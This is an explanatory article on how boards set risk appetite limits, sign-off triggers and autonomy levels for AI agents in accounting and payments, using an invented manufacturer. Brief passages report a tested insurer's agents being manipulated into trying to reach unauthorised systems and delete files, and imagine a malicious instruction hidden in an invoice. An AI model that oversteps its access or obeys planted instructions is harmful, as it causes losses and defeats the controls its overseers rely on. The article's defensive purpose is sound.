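# AI risk appetite statements: how boards limit autonomous AI in financial processes

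## The board, the audit committee and the terms they use

A risk appetite statement is a document in which a board of directors sets out how much risk of each kind the organisation will take. Once a company lets artificial intelligence make entries in its books or send money to suppliers, the statement needs to specify which actions the software may take by itself, up to what amount, and when a person has to approve first. The software is usually an AI agent, an AI system that plans and carries out steps in other systems, such as posting an entry or preparing a payment. A clause on one such agent might read as follows.

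> *This specimen is invented.* The AI agent may post recurring accruals to the ledger without sign-off. No single entry may exceed $20,000, and entries not yet checked may not total more than $400,000. The financial controller must sign off any entry that changes a closed accounting period, whatever its amount. This permission lapses six months after the agent's last validation, or earlier if its model or posting rules change. The chief financial officer reports every breach to the audit committee at its next meeting.

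An accrual is an estimate of a cost for which no bill has arrived yet. Permission to record accruals does not allow an agent to pay anyone. Sign-off means that a named person approves an action before it takes effect. After-the-fact review is weaker because people check entries that are already in the books, and usually only a sample of them.

The $20,000 is a per-item limit, the largest single amount the agent may handle without sign-off. The $400,000 is a cumulative limit, the largest total it may handle before a person or an independent check confirms the work. With only the per-item limit, an agent could post a thousand wrong entries of $19,000 each, $19 million in all, without exceeding its permission.

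The sentence about closed periods describes a trigger, which is a feature of a transaction that requires sign-off even if the amount is $50. Validation is independent testing that the agent is fit for a stated use. The six-month limit is the validation recency, the longest time the company may rely on a test. The permission ends automatically when that time runs out, so nobody has to make the awkward decision to withdraw it. A breach is any failure to follow a limit, a trigger or the validation rule. The figures are placeholders, and a real board would derive its own from the company's accounts and test results.

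### Capacity, appetite, tolerance and limit

The vocabulary comes from bank supervision. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* in 2013. It set common definitions because usage differed between countries and even within single institutions. The FSB wrote the definitions with the largest banks in mind. They are not binding, but an ordinary company can use them almost unchanged. The example in the right-hand column is invented.

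| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk capacity | The most risk the organisation could take before it broke a constraint, such as a capital rule, a need for cash or a duty to customers | A loss of $30 million would break the terms of the company's bank loan |
| Risk appetite | The total amount and the types of risk the board is willing to take, within capacity, to reach its aims | Up to $5 million a year in losses from operating errors |
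| Risk tolerance | The boundary for one specific risk within the appetite | Up to $500,000 a year in losses from wrong payments |
| Limit | A measurable value that an AI system or a process may not pass without a stated consequence | No payment above $20,000 leaves without sign-off |

Each level falls within the one above it. The gap between capacity and appetite is deliberately wide, because a board that planned to use its whole capacity would have nothing left for a bad year. Twenty-five wrong payments of $20,000 each would use up the $500,000 tolerance, so the per-item limit protects the company only if the agent makes few errors or somebody catches them. A board that sets the limit without knowing the error rate cannot tell whether it will keep losses within the company's appetite.

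"Risk tolerance" has the least settled meaning of these terms. The 2013 principles omit it for simplicity, because authors use it with slightly different meanings. The term appears again in the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report that offers financial institutions a menu of practices and is not intended to set a standard. The report defines tolerance as the boundaries of specific risks and proposes that boards consider AI when they set both appetite and tolerance. For example, boards could prohibit fully automated decisions in critical business areas.

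The Financial Stability Board wants limits that are measurable, regularly monitored and unambiguous, and it warns against having so many that the cost of monitoring them outweighs the benefit. "The agent may post only low-risk entries" is too ambiguous because two accountants could disagree about any given entry, whereas a dollar limit is clear and measurable. The Board's principles also use the term "risk profile" for the risk the organisation carries at a given moment. Directors need that figure to tell whether the company is within its risk appetite.

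### Who does what

The board approves the statement, though some boards only "receive" or "note" one that executives have approved. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) observed that boards which approve the statement tend to understand their own risk appetite better. Under the FSB's framework, the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer draft the statement with the board and then turn it into limits for each part of the business.

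Boards do much of their detailed work in committees. A risk committee, where one exists, covers all risks and typically reviews the risk appetite statement before the full board votes. The audit committee is older and has a narrower task. CPAB's *2026 Audit Committee Insights* (2026), from Canada's audit regulator, lists the committee's subjects as financial reporting, internal controls, financial and compliance-related risks, and the external audit. An AI agent that posts accounting entries affects all four.

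The federal rule *§ 240.10A-3 Listing standards relating to audit committees* (eCFR) requires audit committee members at companies listed in the United States to be independent directors, with a few exemptions, and makes the committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the external auditor. The NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* (2026) adds a minimum of three members. The exchange also requires the committee to "discuss policies with respect to risk assessment and risk management", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Bar Group Asks NYSE to Revise Risk Oversight Rule*. Another body may do the detailed work on risk, but the audit committee must still review the process in general terms. A company with a separate risk committee therefore cannot move the AI clause there and leave the audit committee out.

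The chief financial officer runs the finance department and will usually be the executive responsible for the agent. In a bank, a chief risk officer independently monitors whether business lines keep to their limits. Many ordinary companies have no such officer, so the same executive may use the agent, propose its limits and report on whether it kept to them. That overlap is a good reason for somebody else to check.

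Internal audit is the obvious candidate. Its staff test the company's controls and report to the audit committee, and the Financial Stability Board makes them responsible for checking whether breaches are identified, escalated and reported. *Audit Committee Guide* (Lipton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange must have an internal audit function, but that internal auditors are typically employees and so exposed to pressure from above. It therefore recommends that the audit committee have the final say over who leads the function and review that person's pay. This protection would help an internal auditor who has to report that the finance chief's new AI agent exceeded its limit.

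The external auditor is an independent accounting firm that gives an opinion on the financial statements and, at larger US listed companies, on the controls over financial reporting. It does not set the AI's limits, since it would then be auditing its own work, but it will want evidence that those limits operated.

Companies often call this division of labour the three lines of defence. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which has dropped "defence" from the name, published its current version on 8 July 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position*. Management, the first line, owns the risks and runs the controls. The second line provides expertise, monitoring and challenge, and the third, internal audit, gives independent assurance. The Financial Stability Board applies the model to AI by having the first line assess each use of AI, the second maintain an overview of AI risk across the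 organisation, and the third check both.

In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, Marks objects that the scheme's new wording lets almost any adviser into the second line, and notes that the finance department clearly belongs to both the first and the second. He asks which board decision the scheme would change. For an AI agent, it would change at least one, the choice of who validates the agent. The Financial Stability Board considers it essential to keep testing and audit separate from the team that develops the AI. A finance department that built its own agent should therefore not also certify it, whichever line the department is in.

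### The work the agent does

A journal entry records a transaction in the company's ledger as equal debits and credits. When an electricity bill for $12,000 arrives, the entry adds $12,000 to energy costs and $12,000 to what the company owes its suppliers. An accrual is a journal entry for a bill that has not yet arrived. If December's electricity bill will arrive in January, an accountant estimates it, records the estimate in December and reverses it when the actual bill arrives. Since there is no invoice to copy, accruals are easier to get wrong than ordinary entries and harder to check.

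A reconciliation compares two records of the same thing and explains any difference. In an example from the Center for Audit Quality's *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), staff periodically count what is on a warehouse's shelves and compare the count with the inventory in the books. Accountants likewise compare the ledger's cash balance with the bank statement.

A payment run is a batch of supplier payments that the company sends to its bank together. Before adding an invoice to the batch, staff commonly make a three-way match, comparing the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice. Mistakes in a payment run cost more than mistakes in the ledger because the company may never recover money sent to a fraudster, while an accountant can reverse a wrong journal entry the next morning.

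Agents now do parts of all this work. *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close* (Fulmore, 2026) describes products for the monthly close, in which accountants finalise a month's books. The agents prepare reconciliations, draft journal entries, including accruals, and flag unusual movements, then hand the package to a person for sign-off. BlackLine, a maker of accounting software, put its agents on general sale in July 2026. Its competitor FloQast had launched some in March 2025, and Microsoft has a reconciliation agent in preview. For payments, KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) describes an agent that makes the three-way match. In a more ambitious arrangement, a coordinating agent has specialised agents do the matching, research discrepancies and correspond with the supplier, then sends the resolved case for final approval.

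In these descriptions, the agent prepares and someone else approves. The specimen clause goes further by letting entries take effect before anyone has looked at them. David Lee Kuo Chuen, a business professor in Singapore, would allow that only for lesser matters. He told INTHEBLACK, an Australian accountancy magazine, that an agent can draft or recommend but a named human should approve payment releases and material journals. He would also give every agent capable of material actions an expiry date and a financial authority limit, much as companies already limit what each manager may spend.

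All of these tasks fall under internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that give reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are reliable. The definition in US securities law, set out in the eCFR's *§ 240.13a-15 Controls and procedures*, also includes reasonable assurance that the company receives and spends money "only in accordance with authorizations of management and directors". On a plain reading, an agent that pays a supplier outside its permission has made an unauthorised payment even if the company owed the money. The rule also requires management to evaluate these controls every year and, each quarter, any change that has materially affected them or is reasonably likely to. Handing a large block of entries to an agent could well be such a change.

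It is uncertain how many companies have got this far. KPMG's *Global AI in Finance 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,013 senior leaders in 20 countries online in March 2026, all from organisations with annual revenue of at least $250 million, or $500 million in the United States. Active use of AI in finance was 75 percent, compared with 30 percent in 2024, though KPMG calls the two surveys only directionally comparable because the scope of the question changed. The 75 percent figure is probably too high for companies of this size, because 58 percent of respondents came from technology and financial services, KPMG did not weight the answers, and every respondent had direct knowledge of AI use in their own finance function.

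For agents, 537 of the 1,013 respondents (53 percent) placed their organisation at the stage KPMG calls "scaling" or beyond. These stages measure how far deployment has advanced. A company can be scaling its agents while a person still approves every entry, so the figure does not show what share of companies let AI act alone.

### Two meanings of materiality

Accountants and bank supervisors use the word "materiality" differently. Accounting materiality is the size, measured in money, or the nature of a misstatement that would matter to a reasonable investor. Use-case materiality, the sense in which the Financial Stability Board applies the word to AI, is how important a particular use of AI is to the organisation's viability, critical operations and legal duties. An agent that pays wages might never handle a payment large enough to matter to an investor, but if it failed for a week, the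 whole workforce would go unpaid. People who confuse the two meanings could approve such an agent because each payment is small.

### An invented company

Northmere Tools, a fictional manufacturer, has pre-tax income of $60 million a year. Its AI agent prepares 4,000 journal entries a quarter, worth $48 million in total, or $12,000 on average. The entries fall into ten equal groups, each with 400 entries worth $4.8 million in total. All entries in a group follow the same posting rule, such as the one that sets which account freight costs are charged to. Northmere's board has to decide which entries may take effect without sign-off.

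If one of the agent's posting rules is faulty, all 400 entries in its group can be wrong in the same way within a single quarter, whereas a clerk who misreads an invoice gets one entry wrong. Those 400 entries total $4.8 million, or 8 percent of Northmere's pre-tax income for the year.

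## Deciding whether AI needs its own risk appetite statement

A faulty posting rule at Northmere would put errors in the accounts, and a company with a risk appetite statement probably already has a heading for accounting errors. The board could write the agent's limits under that heading, or it could write a separate statement covering all the company's uses of AI. It could also combine the two, with a short general statement on AI and the figures under the existing headings. Bank supervisors mostly leave the choice open, so a board must decide on practical grounds.

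### What a separate statement adds

The best reason for a separate statement is that one AI failure can spread across several kinds of risk. *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), an article on the technology news site DIGIT, recounts a case study from the FSB's sound practices on AI, the final version of which came out in October 2026. A large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no authority to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

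Suppose an agent at Northmere succeeded in deleting a folder of invoices. The head of IT might log a security incident, and the financial controller might log a gap in the accounting records. Unless somebody connected the two entries, the audit committee would read about two minor problems in separate reports.

The same difficulty arises with financial losses when agents share a vendor. Suppose Northmere buys a second agent to prepare supplier payments, and both agents run on one vendor's model. The board tolerates up to $500,000 a year in losses from wrong payments and up to $400,000 a year in ledger correction costs. A bad model update then causes $400,000 in wrong payments that Northmere cannot recover and $350,000 in correction costs. Each loss is within its own tolerance, but one vendor's update has cost the company $750,000.

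A separate statement could address this by limiting total losses from AI, but the board would have to explain how that limit relates to the others. If the board accepts $5 million a year in losses from operating errors and then sets a $1 million limit for AI in a separate statement, a manager could fairly read the total as $6 million. The $1 million should be part of the $5 million. Somebody would also have to decide which losses count as AI losses, such as when an agent prepares a wrong payment and a clerk approves it.

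A good inventory of AI uses would solve much of the problem without a new limit. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's briefing for financial institutions, recommends keeping a central one. If each entry lists the vendor, the model and the processes the agent touches, the finance department can add up the losses from one vendor whenever the board asks.

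A statement that applies only to AI also needs a definition of AI, and that definition can direct attention to the wrong software. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, addresses this in a framework for its examiners. *Super Intelligence* (2026) says that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Northmere might have a ten-year-old script that pays its rent and utility bills automatically. Many people would not call the script AI, so a strict AI statement could restrict an assistant that drafts letters and leave the script unrestricted.

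### What clauses under existing headings miss

Adding AI clauses under the existing headings avoids most of these problems. The controller already reports on accounting errors and the treasurer on payments, so each adds one limit to an existing report instead of producing a new one. This is consistent with one of the FSB's 12 practices, which, as DIGIT summarises it, is to integrate AI-specific risks into an institution's existing risk management framework.

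This approach is weak because a limit on losses does not settle what the board is willing to let software do. Suppose Northmere runs short of cash and an agent chooses which suppliers to pay late. The agent might lose no money and stay within every tolerance, but still offend the only foundry that casts a part Northmere needs. The directors may well want a person to make that choice, but a tolerance for wrong payments would not require it, because none of the payments was wrong.

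Prohibited uses therefore need a place of their own, and a short general statement can provide it. Northmere's might read as follows.

> *This specimen is invented.* Northmere uses AI agents in finance to close its books sooner and to catch errors that people miss. No agent may change its own permissions or choose which suppliers to pay late. No agent may act without sign-off unless the board has approved a clause for that process. Losses that agents cause count towards the existing limits on accounting errors and wrong payments. If this statement and a clause conflict, the stricter one applies.

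The specimen has no dollar figures because they should appear only in the clauses. If a figure appears in both places, somebody will eventually update one copy and forget the other. The specimen's last sentence deals with conflicts between the clauses and the general statement. For example, a payments clause might let an agent release small invoices by itself while the general statement forbids it, and staff need to know which to follow before the agent runs.

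The specimen opens with the company's reasons for using AI because a board accepts risk to achieve something. A board that lists only what agents must not do could overlook the risks of not using AI. For example, the Financial Stability Board warned in its June 2026 consultation that an institution without AI may be less able to monitor and manage fraud.

A company with one agent in one process probably doesn't need a separate general statement. A single clause with a sentence on prohibited uses would be enough. The combined form becomes worthwhile once several departments have agents, particularly if the agents share a vendor.

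### The US position for banks

The OCC issued its framework on 4 November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54. It calls AI "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order. The term covers the technologies that federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the framework applies even to banks whose software is not superhuman. The OCC aims the framework mainly at generative AI and agents because its April 2026 model risk guidance covers other models.

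The OCC says that "banks are not required to define a separate SI risk appetite". It also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. In its view, AI can introduce, amplify or change risks that banks already have, such as operational, compliance and credit risk, and a bank should measure and control AI's contribution to those risks along with their other sources.

The OCC does not require banks to have an AI risk appetite, but the governance part of its framework permits one. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's client alert, the board and senior management "may establish an SI risk appetite". The OCC also suggests that the framework may help banks connect AI risk to their risk appetite, but says they need not aggregate AI risk as a result.

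If AI is not a category of risk, it is less obvious what an AI risk appetite would measure. The most sensible reading is that it would limit how a bank uses AI, while the bank would still count losses under the existing risk categories. For example, a bank could bar agents from releasing payments without sign-off and still record a loss from a wrong payment as an operational loss. This is again the combined form, and it is consistent with everything the OCC wrote on the subject.

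The OCC's framework does not bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the document to assess themselves and did not intend it to create enforceable standards. Banks can still expect examiners to draw questions from it, which is why Morrison Foerster treats it as a guide to what examiners may consider, including the consequences of automated decisions and the degree of human oversight.

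American Banker's opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* similarly predicts that examiners will ask how a bank tests and monitors generative and agentic AI, on grounds of safety and soundness, even though the April guidance excludes both. That seems right, because the OCC still expects every bank to operate safely, soundly and within the law, whatever technology it uses. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* adds that, under its revised policy, the OCC may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices that would not bring the same response at a community bank.

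Large banks are also subject to enforceable standards on risk appetite in general. Appendix D to part 30 of title 12 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) sets minimum standards for a risk appetite statement, risk limits and handling breaches of those limits. The OCC's original proposal covered banks with average total consolidated assets of $50 billion or more, and a bank near that size should check the current threshold. The appendix was still in place on 24 August 2026, when CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations, last checked its copy.

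These standards do not require an AI statement either, but they do mean that a covered bank already has a document that sets limits and a procedure for breaches. If agents become an important source of operational risk at such a bank, leaving them out of that document would be hard to defend, whatever the November framework permits.

### The Financial Stability Board and the banks

Sound Practice 1 in the FSB's final report of 15 October 2026 covers the board's role. According to DIGIT's summary, an institution following it ensures that its adoption of AI fits its business strategy, risk appetite and objectives, with appropriate oversight from senior leaders. The June consultation made almost the same main point and also gave boards the option, described in the previous section, of prohibiting fully automated decisions in critical business areas.

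According to DIGIT, the revisions since June add considerations on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. None of them alters the board's role, but the material on agents affects how to write the clauses. Reuters reported in *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026) that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

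All 12 practices are voluntary, and smaller institutions can adapt them. In its June text, the Financial Stability Board "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them, but cautioned that institutions that follow them must still comply with local law. Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors. If they do, a bank that operates in several countries may face the same questions from supervisors in each, even though no country has to adopt the practices.

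The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and other capital-markets firms, welcomed the chance to respond to the consultation and wrote that its members appreciate the FSB's leadership. Such courtesy is weak evidence of how far banks agree with the practices.

JPMorgan Chase's plans show how quickly a detailed statement could go out of date. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the bank's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, spoke of deploying agents in 2026 that can run by themselves for hours. He thought longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. A board that set a maximum running time in its annual statement in January might want to raise it by the summer if security improved, or lower it if a new attack was discovered.

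Some supervisors also worry about controlling small matters too tightly. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued for a lighter regulatory touch on low-risk uses of AI, according to Campbell (2026) in *Bowman*. She also chairs the FSB committee to which GFMA addressed its letter. A board can apply the same thinking to its statement by leaving out uses that neither move money nor change the accounts, such as an assistant that summarises contracts.

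### Other countries

Outside the United States, too, the binding rules mostly concern risk in general, while most of the advice to boards about AI is guidance.

Australia has one of the firmest rules. Under the prudential regulator's standard CPS 220, the board of a bank or insurer must approve a risk appetite statement that sets a maximum level for each material risk. The standard is binding and applies whatever technology is used. An AI agent that could cause large operating losses would therefore fall under the operational risk limit, even if the statement didn't mention AI.

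In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. It makes the management body responsible for setting the firm's tolerance for risks from information and communication technology. An AI agent is software, so that tolerance has to cover it. The EU's AI Act regulates particular systems and uses, and it does not require a board to write an AI risk appetite statement.

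The United Kingdom comes closer to expecting a risk appetite for a technology. In its supervisory statement SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects the boards of banks with approval to use internal models for capital requirements to set an appetite for model risk, including limits on how the bank uses models, among them AI models. The statement is not itself a rule. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has taken a softer approach in *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice published in October. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) describes the collection's purpose as helping firms apply the existing regulatory framework to AI.

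Canada and Singapore rely on guidelines. Canada's bank supervisor expects boards to approve a risk appetite framework, and its guideline E-23 on model risk, which explicitly covers AI, takes effect in May 2027. In 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published its observations of how banks manage AI models. In November 2025, it proposed broader guidelines that would make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risk. Banks in both countries cannot safely ignore guidance, because supervisors can take a poor response to it into account when they assess a bank.

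A bank operating in all these places could meet the binding rules by adding AI clauses under the existing headings of its risk appetite statement, provided the clauses set real limits and the board had approved them. In Britain, it might also put its AI limits under its appetite for model risk. Agents that follow fixed rules may not count as models, so the bank would need to cover them under operational risk.

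### Listed companies that are not banks

No supervisor asks an ordinary listed company in the United States for its risk appetite, and federal securities law does not require the company to write a risk appetite statement. But Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act does require it to keep internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions take place under management's "general or specific authorization".

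Those words fit AI agents well. A controller who approves one entry gives specific authorisation, while a clause that lets an agent post any recurring accrual of up to $20,000 gives general authorisation. If nobody wrote the clause down, the company may find it hard to show its auditor that anyone authorised the entries. This is the strongest legal reason for a company like Northmere to put the agent's limits in writing, whether or not it calls the document a risk appetite statement.

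Listed companies in the UK and Australia may face further expectations on risk appetite, but neither country's governance code asks for a separate AI statement. The UK Corporate Governance Code asks boards to decide the nature and extent of the principal risks they are willing to take, and the Australian exchange's governance recommendations refer to a risk appetite set by the board. Companies can depart from specific provisions in either code if they explain why.

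If Northmere has no risk appetite statement, its board can control a single agent without writing a complete one. Many companies keep a schedule of authority that lists which managers may approve which transactions, and up to what amount. Northmere could add the agent to such a schedule and have the board approve the change. But these schedules usually list names and amounts, not how much loss the board will accept, so the board would have to record its tolerance in the resolution approving the agent.

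Whichever document a company chooses, it needs numerical limits as well as words. UK government guidance for public bodies describes risk appetite on a five-point scale from "averse" to "eager". In a first discussion, a scale like that helps directors discover that they disagree. But the people who configure the payment system need an amount to enter, and "cautious", like "low-risk", doesn't give them one. The OCC's standards for large banks call for both a qualitative description and quantitative limits, and an ordinary company would do well to include both.

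### What the board keeps and what it delegates

According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC framework suggests that the board and management might set an AI risk appetite, name accountable executives and receive information on material uses. The framework does not divide these tasks between the two, so each company has to do that itself.

A board that meets every two months cannot manage an agent whose posting rules may change any week. The chief financial officer benefits from faster closing and lower costs, so should not decide alone how much error the company will accept in return. Northmere could divide the responsibilities like this.

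| Decision | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which uses of AI the company prohibits | Board | Test results cannot settle what directors are willing to have software decide |
| Whether an agent may act without sign-off in a given process | Board | The company gives up its chance to stop an error before it takes effect |
| The loss the company will tolerate | Board | Shareholders bear the loss |
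| The highest per-item and cumulative limits | Board, on the chief financial officer's proposal | These cap what the agent can do before anyone checks |
| The longest validation recency | Board, with advice from whoever validates the agent | The team that uses the agent has a reason to postpone the test |
| Working limits for each posting rule | Chief financial officer, within the board's limits | They should change as test results come in |
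| Which vendor and model to use | Management | The choice needs technical knowledge and may change often |
| Whether to suspend an agent or lower a limit | Financial controller, immediately | Waiting for a meeting could cost more than an unnecessary suspension |

The arrangement depends on letting managers tighten a limit whenever they like, while only the board can loosen one beyond the maximum it approved. Suppose the board's per-item limit is $20,000. The chief financial officer could start a new posting rule for freight costs at $2,000 and raise it to $10,000 once the tests support that. She would need the board's approval to raise it to $25,000.

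Working limits also need an overall cap. If the chief financial officer gave each of the ten posting rules its own cumulative limit of $60,000, each would be well below the board's $400,000 limit, but together they would allow $600,000 of unchecked entries. The board should therefore apply its cumulative limit to the agent as a whole, and the ledger software should add up the unchecked entries across all ten rules.

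Some directors may prefer to approve every new use of an agent themselves. This is reasonable when the company has only one agent, and it would teach the board a good deal about how the software works. If the company had thirty, routine requests would fill the agenda, and directors might start approving them without much thought. The board could then approve only the first use in each process and let management approve later uses that fall under the same clause of the risk appetite statement.

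The cumulative limit should also apply at the end of the quarter, when the pressure to finish the accounts is greatest. If December has more accruals than the limit allows, the agent can still prepare them, but it must hold the extra entries until the controller has signed them off or someone has checked enough of the earlier ones.

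## Sorting financial processes by how far AI may act alone

Northmere's board decides whether an agent may act without sign-off in a given process, so it needs to know what each agent can do and how much harm it could cause. To work this out, the finance department can list every use of AI, record what each use can read and change, rate it, and then propose a level of autonomy. Somebody outside the department should challenge the ratings before they reach the board.

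### The inventory

Sorting starts with the same inventory that would let Northmere add up one vendor's losses. Some large international banks keep their inventories in dedicated software, according to the Financial Stability Board's June consultation, while some banks with less AI use spreadsheets. A spreadsheet would be enough for Northmere. The banks' entries may give each use's purpose, scope, risk rating, dependencies, approvals and the people responsible. Banks that run agents have also recorded the tools each agent can access.

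A tool is a connection through which an agent acts on another system, for instance to write to a database or make a payment. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents. It uses "action-space" for the range of actions an agent's tools and permissions allow, and treats autonomy, the freedom to decide how to reach a goal, separately. An agent with great freedom but read-only access can produce a bad report, while one that can log in to the bank can send money to the wrong company even if it follows a fixed procedure.

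Some agents operate a computer as a person would, by clicking and typing. These agents can do anything their login permits, so the inventory should list everything the login gives access to, including functions nobody intends the agent to use.

Each row should describe one action. An accounts payable agent might match invoices, assemble the payment run and update supplier records, and those actions may need different levels of autonomy. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework, a bank may also record what an agent is not meant to do and who or what may start it. "What" is included because one agent can start another. A row for Northmere might read as follows.

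In this invented example, an AI agent posts routine accruals, and the financial controller owns the action. The agent reads purchase orders, contracts and past bills. It can change accrual accounts in the ledger but may not change posting rules. The month-end calendar or the agent that coordinates the close triggers it, and its output goes into the monthly accounts and the cash forecast. The action is rated "acts alone within limits" and is rated again if anyone adds a posting rule, a tool or a subsidiary.

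The script that pays Northmere's rent should have a row too.

### Five levels of autonomy

Northmere uses five levels.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | Prepare a figure or document, with no power to enter it in the company's systems | Decide on the result and make the entry themselves |
| Acts after sign-off | Set up an action and carry it out after a named person approves it | Approve or reject each action |
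| Acts alone with after-the-fact review | Carry out the action immediately | Check a sample on a fixed schedule |
| Acts alone within limits | Carry out the action immediately, unless it would pass a limit or meets a trigger | Deal with the exceptions, and make sure that a person or an independent check confirms the work before the total passes the cumulative limit |
| Prohibited | Nothing | Do the work without the agent |

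With sign-off, the agent's figure goes into the books as soon as the approver clicks a button, whereas a draft requires a person to make the entry. That extra effort would be wasted on a $300 invoice, but it is worthwhile for a figure that someone should think about.

An agent under after-the-fact review can also have limits on amounts. The two levels at which an agent acts alone differ in whether a person regularly looks at ordinary items. IMDA orders its own four levels differently, placing an agent that needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, below one that needs no approval but whose work people may audit afterwards. A company can use either order if it defines each level clearly enough for staff to know when they have to act.

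Live monitoring is a useful addition at either level but should not count as sign-off. The OCC framework, as Morrison Foerster summarises it, distinguishes "human-in-the-loop" control, where a person approves an action first, from "human-on-the-loop" control, where a person watches and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. That ability is doubtful when an agent posts hundreds of entries a minute. IMDA warns that agents' speed makes it hard to stop unauthorised actions before they cause harm.

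### What to rate

Consequence is the worst plausible result of a mistake, including the same mistake repeated many times. Reversibility is whether the company can undo the action before anybody relies on it. A wrong entry is easy to correct until the company publishes its results, after which the correction may have to be public.

Access covers everything the agent can reach, whether or not the task requires it. Data sensitivity is higher for wages and bank details than for freight charges. Reliance is how much other processes use the agent's output. A wrong stock count, for example, could cause another agent to order too much steel.

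Autonomy is harder to rate because it is also what the sorting is meant to decide. Raters can avoid this circularity by scoring only the agent's freedom to choose its own steps, assuming that nobody approves anything. The result is what the Financial Stability Board calls inherent risk, the risk before any controls. The Board also asks institutions to assess residual risk, the risk that remains after controls. Without this distinction, a payment agent could get a low rating because a clerk approves every payment, and a manager could then use that rating to argue that the clerk is unnecessary.

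IMDA has organisations weigh similar factors before they deploy an agent, but groups them by whether they affect the severity of a failure (reversibility and access to sensitive data) or its probability (autonomy and task complexity). Access to outside systems affects both, since an agent can leak data to those systems and an attacker can use them to send the agent malicious instructions.

In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore-based firm that sells automation software, used a shorter list to score its internal IT requests before giving them to an agent. It asked how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent proposes a fix that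 an engineer must approve. It does not work on the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

Dayos requires approval for changes to the chart of accounts, the list of accounts a company can post entries to. Northmere should do the same, because one bad change can misdirect every later entry. The case study reports annual licensing savings of $121,000 but gives no error rates, so it is better evidence that a company can sort work this way than that the results are safe.

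### Importance and danger

In Sound Practice 5 of its June text, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) asks institutions to assess a use case's materiality and risk, at the start and afterwards. Risk comes from the attributes that could cause harm, so a use can be very risky even if the organisation hardly depends on it. The FSB's example is an agent that performs a minor task but has access to IT systems or a large amount of sensitive data.

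Suppose Northmere has an agent that files scanned invoices. If it stopped for a week, hardly anyone would notice. But the person who installed it gave it the financial controller's login, so it can also post entries and approve other people's. Someone could exploit that access by hiding a malicious instruction in an invoice. Northmere should give the agent a login that can only file invoices and then rate it again, rather than add a reviewer for the filing.

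Materiality is still worth recording because it shows where the company needs a fallback, such as a person who can prepare the wages by hand.

The OCC's non-binding framework includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. A bank could classify each use by its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" and the degree of human oversight. Transfer of agency appears to mean how far the bank has handed the power to act from people to software. Under these criteria, a simple agent that starts transactions could rank above a sophisticated drafting tool.

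That ranking depends on somebody reading the drafts. An employee can delete a foolish letter that Northmere's assistant writes to a customer, whereas the rent script sends money to the wrong account if it reads the wrong line of a file. If the company later lets the assistant send letters without review, the old rating is wrong, even though the model is the same.

A system's sophistication does affect how likely it is to make errors. A tester can try every rule in a simple script, but an agent that plans its own steps can fail in ways nobody thought to test. A sensible compromise is to base an agent's level of autonomy mainly on what it has the power to do, and the amount of testing on its complexity.

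### Five processes at Northmere

Northmere's finance team scores five actions from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on each factor, assuming nobody approves anything. A high score for reversal means the action is hard to undo. The scores are invented.

| Action | Consequence | Reversal | Freedom | Access | Data | Reliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine accrual | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
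| Bank reconciliation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Supplier payment | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Revenue estimate | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Change of supplier bank details | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 16 |

The totals put the actions in a plausible order, but they are not enough to set the levels. A supplier payment and a revenue estimate both score 14, but for different reasons, and they need different treatment. The problem is more serious for the filing agent with the controller's login. A rater who thought only about filing would give it 3 for access and 1 for everything else, for a total of 8. A routine accrual, the safest action in the table, has the same total.

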